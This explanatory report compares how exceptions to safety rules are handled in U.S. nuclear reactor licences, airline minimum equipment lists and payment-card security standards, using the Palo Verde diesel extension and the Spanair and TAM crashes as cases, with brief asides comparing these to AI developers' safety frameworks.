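The basic rule, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the federal regulations (reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*), requires every reactor licence to include technical specifications, which the applicant proposes and derives from its safety analysis. These include limiting conditions for operation, defined as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". A condition might require two working emergency generators, for example. When a reactor no longer meets a condition, the operator must shut it down or follow "any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until the reactor meets the condition again.

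The second option is a narrow exception clause, because the operator can use only the actions already in the licence and can't devise and approve its own substitute when the need arises.

Operators have no such option when a reactor exceeds a safety limit, which is a limit on a quantity such as pressure that protects the barriers holding in the radioactive material. They must shut the reactor down and can't restart it until the NRC agrees. The stricter rule makes sense because exceeding a safety limit means that something has already gone wrong, while a broken generator matters only if something else goes wrong while it is out of service.

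Shutting down carries some risk in both cases. The fuel keeps producing heat for a long time afterwards, so the plant still needs pumps and electricity. Stopping a reactor at full power also disturbs the systems that supply cooling water. An old NRC analysis compared shutting down with continuing to run while safety systems were degraded. In its data, plants had lost their main supply of cooling water 39 times in 66 plant-years, or about once every 20 months per plant. The comparison depended mostly on how likely the shutdown was to cause such a loss.

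### One broken diesel, hour by hour

Reactors normally power their emergency pumps from the grid. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lochbaum, 2017), the rules require at least two lines to the grid and at least two backup sources on site, which are diesel generators at nearly every American plant. If the grid fails, the diesels start within seconds. Having two lets the plant cool the core even if one doesn't start.

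Suppose one of the two diesels fails a test at noon on a Monday. The deadlines vary between plants. The first deadline in the table comes from an older licence in the NRC's files, and the next two come from a page of another plant's licence, which the NRC also published. The last two are the usual shutdown times for this kind of failure.

| Deadline | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
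| Monday, 1 p.m. | Checked the remaining power sources |
| Tuesday, noon | Ruled out a shared fault in the second diesel, or started it to show that it works |
| The next Monday, noon | Repaired the broken diesel |
| If they haven't, 6 p.m. that day | Brought the reactor to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still hot |
| Midnight at the end of Tuesday | Brought it to cold shutdown, with the coolant below boiling point |

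The NRC now calls the seven days allowed for the repair the completion time, formerly the allowed outage time. The 24-hour check is probably the most important step before the repair, because two diesels of the same make, with the same oil and maintenance crew, can easily have the same defect. The plant would then have no reliable backup.

The second licence also sets a limit of 14 days from the moment the plant first failed to meet the condition. Without this limit, consecutive exceptions could leave the plant without its full set of power sources for weeks, even if each repair was on time. For example, a grid line might fail on day six, just before the diesel generator is back in service, and start a new repair period. The other diesel generator might then fail before the line is repaired.

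None of these steps replaces the missing diesel. For up to a week the public has less protection than the licence normally requires, so the rule would fail an equivalence test. American reactors have to meet a single-failure criterion, which requires them to cope with certain accidents even if a component fails at the same time. A plant with only one working diesel can't do that if that diesel fails. In a letter, the NRC (2017) describes the allowed outage time as a temporary relaxation of the criterion. The justification is that the gap is short and an accident during it is unlikely.

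### When the licence lists no action

Nobody can foresee every combination of failures. A licence may include an action for one broken pump but none if both pumps fail together. A general rule, called limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.3 in modern licences, covers such gaps. It also applies when operators miss a deadline and the licence doesn't specify what to do next.

Under the usual version of this rule for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type in the United States, operators have one hour to begin the shutdown. Counting from the start of that hour, they must reach hot standby within seven hours, hot shutdown (a cooler state) within 13 and cold shutdown within 37. If they repair one of the pumps in hour five, and the licence includes an action for a single broken pump, they can stop the shutdown and follow that action instead.

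The idea is old, although the time limits have changed. One early licence published by the NRC gave operators eight hours to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown, unless they corrected the problem first. In all these versions, the reactor must shut down when the licence does not cover the situation. A manager who thinks a new combination of faults is harmless may be right, but needs the NRC's agreement to keep the reactor running.

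### Adding up the risk

The NRC can judge a time limit by how much an outage of that length adds to the chance of core damage (serious overheating of the fuel). Engineers estimate the yearly frequency of core damage with all the equipment working and with one item out of service. They then multiply the difference by the fraction of a year that the item is out of service to get the added probability.

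Suppose the normal frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 50,000 years, and it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one diesel out of service. The difference is 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

- Three days add 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 3/365, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ (one chance in four million).
- Fourteen days add 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 14/365, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (one in 870,000).

The NRC's main guidance on such calculations is Regulatory Guide 1.177, *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011). Its guideline for a small increase is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, each time the plant uses the allowance. This hypothetical plant would reach that level after about 12 days, so three days is well within the guideline and 14 days slightly exceeds it. For a one-time extension, the guideline rises to 10⁻⁵ if the plant takes effective compensatory measures, such as bringing in temporary generators. The plant could then run for four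 months with one diesel.

Limiting the risk from each use doesn't limit the total risk over a year. If the plant took its diesels out of service for three days on ten occasions in a year, each occasion would meet the guideline, but together they would add 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to that year's risk. For this reason, NRC staff also consider the effect on yearly risk when a plant asks for a permanent change.

The result also depends heavily on the chance of a shared fault. Say the second diesel normally has a 2% chance of failing when needed. If engineers can't rule out that it has the defect that broke the first, they might put the chance at 50%, which makes the risk of having neither diesel in an emergency 25 times higher. Engineers can therefore justify a much longer repair if they know why the first diesel broke.

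The early limits were cautious. According to the NRC's letter, the first licences were written when regulators had less operating experience and cruder risk estimates, and they typically allowed a diesel generator to be out of service for 72 hours. Palo Verde, in Arizona, started with the 72-hour limit, which the NRC raised to ten days in 2006.

### Limits that change with the state of the plant

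A fixed time limit for repairs doesn't account for other equipment that is out of service. Running for ten days without a diesel generator might be fine if everything else works, but it could be reckless if a grid line is also down. In 2017 the NRC allowed the Vogtle plant in Georgia to use risk-informed completion times, which the operator calculates from the total risk of the plant's current condition. Under an NRC-approved programme, the operator may extend some limits without asking the NRC each time.

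In the usual version, the added core-damage probability may not exceed 10⁻⁵. With the difference of 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year from the example, a diesel generator could be out of service for a third of a year, or 122 days. The operator has to recalculate when the plant's condition changes, so the time limit can shrink during the repair. If a pump then broke and the difference rose to 4 × 10⁻⁴ a year, the limit would be about nine days, or less if the plant had already used up part of the allowed probability.

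A 30-day backstop also applies, however low the calculated risk. In the first case, it cuts the calculated 122 days to 30. This is sensible because the result depends on the accuracy of the model, and engineers may have left out an important fault. The backstop also stops an operator from using a low risk estimate to justify never making the repair.

### When the repair will overrun

Suppose the time limit expires at noon and mechanics need nine more hours to finish testing the repaired diesel. The operators would have to begin shutting down the reactor, then restart it soon afterwards. In such cases the company running the plant can ask for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion. NRC guidance describes this as a decision, "under certain limited circumstances", not to enforce a licence condition when specific safety criteria are met.

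The plant's operator usually makes the request by telephone, because there is so little time, and then submits it in writing. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules*, a summary of a 2026 federal notice, explains that requests are voluntary and must justify the safety basis and evaluate the possible consequences. In the example, the operator would have to argue that running for nine more hours is no more dangerous than shutting down unnecessarily. If the NRC agrees, it sends a letter confirming its reasons and how long the relief lasts. A plant that needs longer relief normally has to apply to change its licence.

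The licence condition stays in force when the NRC grants discretion. According to staff guidance from the 1990s, the NRC recognises that the plant will violate its licence and chooses not to enforce compliance for a set period. Staff should still consider penalties for whatever caused the problem. This is useful because a plant can get a little more time for a repair without being excused for poor maintenance. If the diesel broke because the plant had skipped oil changes for a year, the NRC can excuse the nine hours and still penalise the plant for the missed oil changes.

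Discretion depends on the judgement of officials, who don't always agree. In May 1994 the NRC found that its staff had applied the policy inconsistently and set up a team to review it, while the agency's Inspector General carried out a separate assessment. Even so, EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a set of critical slides, treats these notices as better practice than the NRC's handling of many other violations, which it says the agency tolerates without any formal analysis.

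In an emergency, a plant may not have time to call the NRC. Section 50.54(x) lets it depart from its licence without prior permission if it must act immediately to protect the public and its staff can see no permitted action that would give adequate protection. For example, the only quick way to get water to an overheating core might be through a valve that the licence requires operators to keep shut. A licensed senior operator must approve the step, and the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most. Unlike discretion, the emergency rule does not cover a plant that wants to keep running for nine more hours to avoid the cost of a shutdown.

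### Palo Verde, December 2016

The repair at Palo Verde was going to take weeks, far longer than enforcement discretion is meant to cover, so the operator asked the NRC to amend the licence.

The NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), a special inspection report, describes the failure. On 15 December 2016, operators were running one of the Unit 3 reactor's two diesel generators for a routine test. At 3:56 a.m. the oil-pressure alarm tripped because a connecting rod had broken, throwing oil and pieces of metal across the room. The operators immediately declared the diesel out of service, which started a ten-day clock, and declared an emergency alert 14 minutes later. Nobody was hurt, there was no fire, and the reactor stayed at full power.

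The ten-day limit was due to expire early on Christmas morning. On 21 December the operator, Arizona Public Service, applied to extend it to 21 days, and the NRC approved this two days later. On 30 December the company asked for 62 days, which the NRC approved on 4 January 2017, a day before the first extension expired.

The company put several compensating controls in place, and the NRC considered them before it approved the extension. Lewis (2016), in *Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station*, lists three portable diesel generators, an extra pump for the steam generators, and two larger generators that the plant already had for a total loss of power. The company also promised not to schedule optional maintenance on the second diesel, the transformers or the power lines.

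The second amendment also required the company to shut down the reactor if it found that the same fault could disable the other diesel. It found no such fault. The broken rod had a fatigue crack that had probably started in 2013, most likely because an earlier failure, in 1986, had left part of the engine slightly out of line. Technicians had scanned the rod with ultrasound in October 2013, but the crack was too small for their equipment to detect. The inspectors concluded that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen the failure and found no violations.

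The reactor ran for 57 days after the failure, according to an *Arizona Republic* story summarised by SEJ (2017). The lack of an accident is weak evidence that the decision was right, since an accident would have been very unlikely even if the risk had been ten times too high.

When deciding whether to send inspectors, an NRC analyst calculated that the failure had added about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance of core damage, assuming that the diesel had already been unusable for 30 days before the test. At that rate, 62 days would add about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is well above the ordinary guideline of 10⁻⁶ but below the 10⁻⁵ guideline for one-time extensions with compensatory measures. The real figure was probably much lower, because the analyst also assumed that the diesels shared a fault and did not count the portable generators. The staff who approved the second extension concluded that it met the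 guidelines "by a large margin".

### The dissent and the NRC's answer

The objections began inside the NRC with Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at Palo Verde and other plants in the region. He filed two formal dissents arguing that both extensions departed from the agency's rules and practices, and the NRC appointed a panel to review them. The main public critic was David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. He had received leaked documents about the dispute.

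Lochbaum makes his main legal argument in his letter to the commissioners, *Two Faceted Approach to LOCA/LOOP Licensing Basis* (2017). NRC design rules require a plant to be able to cool its core after a pipe break even if it has lost outside power and one more component fails. With one diesel generator already broken, Palo Verde couldn't have done this if the other had failed too. The NRC replied that staff don't have to assume a second failure during an allowed outage.

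The NRC seems right about this. If the design rule applied in full during every repair, a plant with two diesels could not run for even an hour with one broken, and the 72-hour limit would always have been unlawful. But once the NRC has set aside the need for a second backup, the main protection left is that the outage will be short, and at Palo Verde the limit had gone from three days to ten and then to 62. The NRC conceded that the length matters, writing that the question was not whether to allow such extensions "but to what extent".

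The NRC's guidance set the limit at 14 days. In March 2017, the NRC rejected a petition to withdraw the extensions, arguing that the portable generators met the intent of the guidance (NRC, 2017). It added that the limit might need updating because plants had acquired a lot of emergency equipment since the Fukushima accident of 2011. That is a fair reason to revise the limit, but it would have been more convincing if the NRC had done so before granting an extension more than four times as long.

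Lochbaum also pointed to the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan. One of the two diesels on its Unit 1 reactor broke during a test in May 2015, and the owner asked for 65 days to repair it. The owner withdrew the request after NRC staff said they intended to refuse it, and the reactor restarted only on 29 July, after the repair. The default action worked as written, and the plant lost weeks of output. The NRC said the two cases differed because Cook's owner couldn't identify the cause of the failure or rule out the same fault in the other diesel, and hadn't shown that its risk model was sound. The NRC also admitted that staff had wrongly listed the lack of protection against a second failure among their reasons for planning to refuse the request.

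The distinction works well for the second Palo Verde extension but less well for the first, which the NRC granted eight days after the failure so that the company could continue both its repair and its analysis of the data. The review panel noticed the same weakness. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports the panel's finding that the first approval didn't adequately document how staff had assessed the chance of a shared fault or why they had settled on 21 days. The approval also lacked the condition about shutting down if such a fault turned up, and the staff couldn't give the panel a sufficient reason for leaving it out.

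The panel made 18 observations, many of them critical. It saw no discernible difference between the Cook and Palo Verde requests, and found that staff hadn't strictly followed the 14-day guidance or independently checked the company's risk figures for the first extension. It also criticised the company's risk model for assuming that no other equipment would be out of service for testing or maintenance. This assumption made the risk estimate somewhat too low, because the company had promised to avoid only optional maintenance and routine work continued. Lochbaum takes the criticism to mean that the model had everything else working perfectly, which is probably too strong because such models normally count random breakdowns separately.

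A majority of the panel still thought the NRC was right to approve both extensions, which baffled Lochbaum. The two positions are compatible, since officials can reach a defensible decision and document it badly. But a poorly documented decision sets a bad precedent, because the next plant can cite the 62 days without showing that its own case is as strong.

The NRC accepted part of the criticism in a September 2017 letter, agreeing that staff should have explained the Palo Verde decision more clearly. The letter also described a plan to review the guidance, including whether to set a maximum outage time even where the calculated risk is low. The agency's record shows that one of the officials who reviewed the letter formally declined to endorse it.

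NRC's *Amendment to Renewed Facility Operating License* and similar changes have since allowed Palo Verde to calculate its own completion times. If the same diesel broke today and the calculated risk was low enough, the plant could probably run for 30 days without asking permission. To run for another 27 days, as it did in 2017, it would still need the NRC's approval.

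## Airliners dispatched with defects

An airliner may carry passengers for days with a known defect, such as a failed landing light or a disabled thrust reverser. The airline checks its minimum equipment list, which the regulator approved in advance, for the conditions for flying with the defect and the deadline for repairing it. If a part matters for safety and isn't on the list, the aircraft can't carry passengers until someone repairs it. Two airliners flying with defects allowed under such lists crashed, in São Paulo in 2007 and Madrid in 2008, killing 353 people in all. Both crashes show how a lawful exception can go wrong, although the defective equipment alone did not cause either one.

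### A ban with an approved exception

In the United States, section 91.213 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment*, bans takeoff with any inoperative instrument or equipment. An exception applies only if the aircraft has an approved minimum equipment list, the operator has written permission to use the list, the aircraft's records describe the defect, and the pilots follow every condition on the list. Section 121.628 has a similar ban and exception for airlines.

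The list can never include equipment that the certification rules require and that is essential for safety in all conditions, or equipment that must work under an airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory safety order.

American airlines have had such lists since 1953. According to an undated rulemaking notice, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had decided that an aircraft could keep its certified level of safety without all its certified equipment. An airliner carries equipment for every kind of flight it might make, and no single flight needs all of it. The FAA's guidance document *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) gives the examples of de-icing equipment on a flight that meets no ice and a landing light on an aircraft that won't fly at night.

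In cases like these, the airline can pass an equivalence test by restricting the flight. Other deferrals (postponed repairs) rely on duplicate equipment or on pilots doing by hand what a machine normally does, which leaves less margin if something else fails. The FAA's official standard, an "acceptable level of safety", is looser than equivalence.

### Who writes the list

The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, usually while the FAA is certifying the aircraft. A board of FAA specialists develops the proposal, and the agency approves the result. Each airline then writes its own list from the master list, leaving out equipment it doesn't have and adding detailed procedures. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but never looser. For example, an airline could allow three days for a repair where the master list allows ten.

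An FAA inspector must approve the airline's list and every later change before it takes effect. An airline therefore can't do what Anthropic did in May 2025, when it loosened a requirement on its own just before having to meet it.

Anyone who wants to add an item must explain what happens if the aircraft takes off with it broken, how much work this adds for the pilots, and how it would affect them in an emergency. They must also identify "the next most critical failure", meaning the further breakdown that would matter most.

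The FAA keeps master lists general because many airlines use them, but it requires each airline's own list to be specific. Inspectors may not approve an entry such as "May be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use." For one navigation instrument, the master entry might be "As required by 14 CFR", which doesn't tell a pilot whether the flight may depart. An acceptable airline entry would allow the instrument to be inoperative if the flight stays below 24,000 feet, which anyone can check against the flight plan. Google DeepMind's permission to "otherwise assess" its security as adequate would presumably be too vague to meet this requirement.

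### One broken reverser, from landing to repair

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing. Suppose an aircraft lands at 10 a.m. on 26 January and the reverser on its right engine doesn't open. This hypothetical airline's list requires only one of the two reversers to work and allows ten days to repair the other.

The pilots record the defect in the aircraft's technical log, and a mechanic finds the matching entry in the list. An "(M)" in the entry marks a maintenance procedure to complete before the next flight. Here the mechanic locks the reverser shut so it can't open in the air. An "(O)" marks an operating procedure, usually for the pilots, such as a particular way of handling the thrust levers on landing.

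The mechanic then puts an "inoperative" placard in the cockpit, logs the deferral and releases the aircraft for service. The dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground, adds the defect to the flight's release document and allows for its effects, perhaps by avoiding a short runway. The captain, the dispatcher and the airline share responsibility for the aircraft's airworthiness, so the captain has to be satisfied with these steps before accepting the aircraft.

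If the pilots discover a defect while taxiing, the airline must repair or defer it before they apply power for takeoff. From then on, the list no longer applies, and the pilots follow their procedures for failures in flight. The airline must still deal with the defect before the next takeoff.

The deadline depends on the item's repair category:

| Category | Time for the repair | Deadline if logged on 26 January | Can the airline extend it alone? |
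|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stated in the item's entry | Varies | No |
| B | 3 days | End of 29 January | Once |
| C | 10 days | End of 5 February | Once |
| D | 120 days | End of 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | No |

The day of discovery doesn't count, so an airline has slightly longer than the number of days in the table. Some category A limits are in flights or flying hours instead of days, and these start when the airline defers the repair.

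An airline can extend a category B or C deadline once without the FAA's approval, by no more than the original period. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours. The reverser in the example is in category C, so it could stay broken until the end of 15 February. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval, as does any extension in categories A and D. Letting an airline double its own deadline is fairly generous, but the FAA hears about it quickly and can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it.

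An airline could also routinely put off repairs until the deadline. To prevent this, the FAA expects supervisors to review how many deferred defects each aircraft has, why each repair is delayed and when it will happen. If the airline is waiting for a part, someone should check that it has a valid order with a firm delivery date. Once the deadline passes, the aircraft may not fly until mechanics have made the repair.

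### Defects that aren't on the list

Any equipment that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list must work, so the list doesn't need to mention wings or rudders. By contrast, an AI developer can often do whatever its framework doesn't address. Airlines handle trivial defects, such as a broken seat-back screen, through a separate programme for equipment that has no effect on safety.

If an unlisted part breaks at an airport where nobody can repair it, the airline can apply for a special flight permit, often called a ferry permit, which section 91.213 allows despite the general ban. The FAA grants these permits for limited purposes, such as flying an aircraft to a repair base. The applicant must explain how the aircraft falls short of the rules and what restrictions would make the flight safe. Unlike a deferral, a ferry permit does not keep the aircraft in commercial service, and the flight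 normally carries no passengers.

The rules are looser for many small aircraft without turbine engines. Their pilots may fly with a broken item and no minimum equipment list if no rule requires the item and a qualified pilot or mechanic decides that it isn't a hazard. This exception relies on one person's judgement on the day, much as some AI frameworks do. The FAA has confirmed in a legal letter that even owners of these aircraft may not leave equipment broken indefinitely.

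### Several defects at once

Each item on a list is assessed largely on its own. Assessing every combination would hardly be possible, because a list of 200 items has 19,900 possible pairs of defects and about 1.3 million possible groups of three. Considering the next most critical failure helps, because it takes one more breakdown into account. But that failure is only a possibility during the flight, whereas a second deferred defect is already present at departure.

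Some entries deal with a known conflict by requiring another item to work. On the aircraft that crashed in Madrid, for instance, a parking brake indicator could be out of service only if the anti-skid brakes and the takeoff warning were working.

For most combinations of defects, airline staff have to spot any problem themselves. Under the FAA's guidance, they should be aware of how multiple deferrals can affect safety, including if something else fails during the flight. The guidance sets no maximum number of deferrals per aircraft and doesn't require anything like the calculation that some nuclear plants use to shorten a repair deadline when other equipment breaks. An aircraft with either a locked thrust reverser or faulty automatic brakes may be safe enough to land on a short, wet runway, but one with both defects may not be, and a busy dispatcher has to notice this in time.

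### Spanair 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 was waiting to take off from Madrid with 172 people aboard. According to *Report A-032/2008* (2011) by CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigation commission, the pilots noticed a very high reading from a temperature probe, which had reached 104°C. The probe measures the outside air temperature, which helps to set the limit on engine thrust, and has a heater to keep ice off it. The heater should work only in flight, but it was running on the ground. The pilots returned to the parking area.

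A technician found item 30.8 in Spanair's minimum equipment list. It allowed the aircraft to fly with the probe heater inoperative if there was no known or expected icing on the route, and gave Spanair ten days to repair the heater. The day was clear and about 28°C. The technician's supervisor and the captain agreed to defer the repair, so the technicians disconnected the heater by pulling its circuit breaker, labelled the display "inoperative" and logged the defect. The aircraft began taxiing again about half an hour after it had returned.

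The aircraft took off at 14:24 with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable surfaces give a wing extra lift at low speed, and without that lift the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 154 people. CIAIAC found that the pilots had forgotten to extend the flaps and slats and had missed the mistake in several later checks. A takeoff warning should have sounded when they applied power, but it did not.

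The overheating probe may have been a sign that the takeoff warning wasn't working. Defense Daily explains that a single relay, R2-5, turns the probe heater on and the takeoff warning off at takeoff. If the relay had wrongly switched to its in-flight setting on the ground, the probe would have overheated and the warning would have been disabled. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because CIAIAC still couldn't reliably establish why the warning had failed after three rounds of tests on the relay.

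Deferring the heater repair appears to have been within the rules, since the heater was on the list, there was no ice, and the technicians completed the steps. But the takeoff warning wasn't on Spanair's list, so it had to work. If it had already failed, the aircraft was unfit to fly, whatever the list allowed for the heater. The technician said he hadn't suspected a link between the two systems and hadn't thought to check the maintenance manual. The manual might not have helped much, because its troubleshooting advice covered a heater that failed to work in flight, not one that ran on the ground. A separate diagram did show the heater's connection to the relay.

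CIAIAC doesn't list the deferral among the causes of the accident. It blames the pilots' errors, with the silent warning and poor crew coordination during interruptions as contributing factors. COPAC, the professional body for Spain's airline pilots, objected in its *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that parts of the report could lead readers to misunderstand its conclusions. Leaving the deferral off the list of causes seems fair, since disconnecting the heater didn't disable the warning. But the deferral was a missed chance to ground the aircraft. It removed the only visible symptom of what may have been a more serious fault, and item 30.8 didn't require anyone to find out why the heater was running. By contrast, when a diesel generator breaks at a nuclear plant, the operators may have a day to rule out a shared fault in the other one.

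Spanair's operations department had found a spare aircraft and authorised its use, but the pilots decided to wait for the technicians' verdict. The head of maintenance in Madrid later said it was normal not to check the manual at the parking stand, because that would have meant taking the aircraft out of service. Deferring a repair is quick and convenient for everyone involved, so it is tempting to do that instead of diagnosing the fault.

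The flight recorder showed the probe overheating on the ground six times between 18 and 20 August, but pilots logged only three of the episodes. After each of the first two entries, technicians tested the system, couldn't reproduce the fault and returned the aircraft to service. The ten-day repair deadline didn't apply while staff kept signing off the intermittent fault as fixed, because Spanair hadn't deferred any repairs. It became relevant only after the third entry, less than an hour before the crash.

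Poor records probably made the pattern harder to see. CIAIAC reviewed six months of entries in the aircraft's log, excluding routine inspections, and found that about 76% didn't refer to the relevant maintenance instructions.

CIAIAC made 33 safety recommendations after the accident. The European regulator issued an airworthiness directive within months. American accident investigators urged checks of the takeoff warning and pointed to a similar incident involving an MD-83 in June 2007, more than a year before the crash.

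### TAM 3054

On 17 July 2007, an Airbus A320 of the Brazilian airline TAM failed to stop after landing at Congonhas airport in São Paulo and hit a building. The crash killed all 187 people aboard and 12 on the ground. The right engine's thrust reverser was out of service, which TAM's minimum equipment list allowed, according to *The A 320 Overrun in Sao Paulo July 2007*, a paper for a society of air safety investigators. Airbus (2007) confirmed in a message to operators that TAM's procedure for landing with this defect matched the current master list.

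The procedure was for the pilots to pull both thrust levers back to idle before touchdown and then select reverse on both, even though only one reverser would open. According to an FAA safety alert, the first step is very important on an A320 because it disconnects the automatic thrust control and prepares the automatic brakes and ground spoilers to work on landing. The spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway.

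According to FlightGlobal, Brazil's accident investigation centre, CENIPA, found that the right thrust lever had apparently stayed at the climb setting, so the spoilers and automatic brakes didn't activate. The crew didn't begin braking with the pedals until six seconds after the main wheels touched down. They were anxious about conditions at Congonhas and may have thought the aircraft was sliding on water. CENIPA calculated that the aircraft had enough runway to stop even without reverse thrust.

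The loss of the reverser's braking force therefore doesn't explain the accident. CENIPA considered whether the pilots had left the lever in the wrong place or a fault had made the aircraft's systems register the wrong position. The deferral may have had nothing to do with the crash if there was a fault, but it may well have contributed if the pilots made a mistake, because a broken reverser on one side gave them a reason to treat the two levers differently. Either way, the assessment behind the deferral had to cover both stopping distance and what might happen if tired or anxious pilots got the special procedure wrong.

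Airbus responded by reminding airlines to set all thrust levers to idle on landing, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus cleared to release TAM accident flight record*, and the FAA's alert repeated the advice. This was a modest remedy, since TAM's procedure already required pilots to do so. A cockpit warning would probably do more. Airbus had already developed one that sounds a continuous chime and shows a red light if one lever is in reverse while the other is above idle, according to an earlier accident report copied in the forum thread *TAM A320 crash at Congonhas, Brazil*.

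## Substitute controls in payment and defence security

A shop that can't meet one of the card industry's security rules may use a different protection indefinitely if it protects card data about as well. An American defence contractor may go without some required protections and not replace them with anything, but usually for no more than 180 days. In both schemes, outside assessors are supposed to check many of the companies, and the companies pay them.

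### When a substitute counts

Businesses that handle card payments have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), currently in version 4.0.1 (2024). The Council writes the standard but takes no part in enforcing it, according to its *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report*. The card brands and the banks that process merchants' card payments enforce it.

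Appendix B of the standard accepts a compensating control when a company can't meet a requirement as written because of "legitimate and documented technical or business constraints". The substitute must:

- meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement
- provide "a similar level of defense"
- go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements
- deal with any extra risk that comes from not meeting the original
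- work now and in the future.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* gives an old system that nobody can update as the typical case for a substitute control. In *All About INFI*, a set of training slides from the Council, O'Connor and Bloomfield rule out two common excuses, pleasing customers and poor planning. A retailer that forgot to budget for new tills therefore shouldn't qualify. Other cases are harder to judge, because a company could replace almost any old system at some price. The appendix doesn't define a business constraint, so the assessor has to decide when the price is high enough to count as one.

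The last condition also means that a company can't use a substitute to make up for a task it missed. A company that missed a required network scan in March can't offer better monitoring in September instead, because an intruder may have been in the network during the months between.

SecureTrust's *Compensating Control Requirements for PCI* interprets the conditions as requiring a control as effective as the original. The word "similar" sounds a little looser than that, and looser than the "same level of assurance" in Anthropic's 2025 clause. But it is easier to apply, because the standard states the objective for most requirements, so the assessor knows what the substitute has to achieve.

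### An old server that can't encrypt passwords

PCI DSS requires administrators who log in over a network to send their passwords encrypted, so that an eavesdropper can't read them. Suppose a hotel chain's booking server is too old to do this. The chain must fill in the worksheet in Appendix C, which has six fields:

| Field | What the hotel chain might write |
|---|---|
| Constraints | The server accepts only unencrypted logins, and its maker has gone out of business. A replacement has to connect to 40 hotels and will take 14 months. |
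| Definition of the controls | Administrators make an encrypted connection to a gateway. One cable in a locked cabinet joins the gateway to the server, which refuses logins from anywhere else. Only two people can use the gateway, and it reports every login. |
| Objective | Original: nobody can read a password on its way to the server. Substitute: the same. |
| Identified risk | An intruder who takes over the gateway, or opens the cabinet and taps the cable, could read passwords. |
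| Validation | A tester recorded a week of traffic on the office network and found no readable passwords. Logins from three other computers failed. |
| Maintenance | Staff inspect the cabinet and the gateway's settings every month, and repeat the tests after any change to the network. |

This would probably pass, because the unencrypted password travels along one guarded cable instead of the office network. The fourth field is the most useful, because the company has to write down what the substitute doesn't cover. Here the substitute adds a gateway that could be attacked, so the chain has to explain how it protects the gateway. It wouldn't need one if the server could encrypt passwords itself.

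The company does not have to state in any of the six fields when it will meet the original requirement. The chain mentions 14 months only to explain its constraint, so it would not miss a deadline if the replacement took three years.

### Protections the company already owes

The chain might have preferred something cheaper, such as longer passwords and locking accounts after a few wrong guesses. The PCI Security Standards Council gives nearly this example of measures that cannot count as a substitute. Neither measure prevents interception, and someone who reads a password off the network can log in on the first try, however long the password is. The standard also already requires such measures for passwords, and a measure that is already required cannot replace a missing one. Without this rule, a company with two required protections could drop one and cite the other as its substitute. The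 same rule would stop an AI developer whose filter is late from citing account monitoring that its framework already required.

A company may count a measure as a substitute if the standard requires it in another area but not for the item under review. It may also combine existing measures with new ones. In the Council's example, a supplier hasn't yet issued an update for a flaw that attackers can exploit over the network. The substitute would include dividing up the company's internal network, letting only the devices that need the vulnerable connection reach it, and monitoring all traffic going there.

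The assessor must evaluate every compensating control against all of the conditions at each annual assessment. A control that passed last year can fail this year if the systems around it have changed. For instance, the hotel's gateway would be useless if a technician had connected the server directly to the office network. The company must also keep the control effective between assessments and describe it in the compliance report it sends to whoever asked for one, such as its bank.

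So the chain could keep its gateway for ten years if it passed ten annual assessments. But it should lose the exception sooner if the constraint disappears, for example if another firm starts selling an update for the old server.

### Choosing a different method

Version 4.0 added the customized approach as a second way to depart from the text. A company designs its own control to meet a requirement's stated objective, even if no constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as written. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (June 2026) explained that compensating controls are for companies that *cannot* meet a requirement as stated, while the customized approach is for those that *choose* to meet it differently. For example, a hotel chain with modern servers might replace administrators' passwords with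 hardware keys so that there is no password to intercept.

A company that chooses a customized control has to produce more evidence. It must write a risk analysis for each control, record what it tested, how and with what result, and keep collecting evidence that the control works. The assessor then has to devise new tests, because the standard's ready-made ones don't fit. Some requirements don't allow the customized approach at all. A company that fills in a self-assessment questionnaire can't use it either, though it may bring in a qualified assessor to do so. If a customized control falls short, the company can't add a compensating control to make up for it and has to improve the control's design.

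It seems fair to ask more of a company that could have followed the rule. But some companies are presumably tempted to describe a preference as a constraint so that they can use the less demanding worksheet. An assessor can guard against this by asking for the supplier's letter or the replacement quote that proves the constraint.

### Defence contractors get a deadline

The Pentagon's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024) sets rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. At the middle of its three levels, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements. The contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the gap could do.

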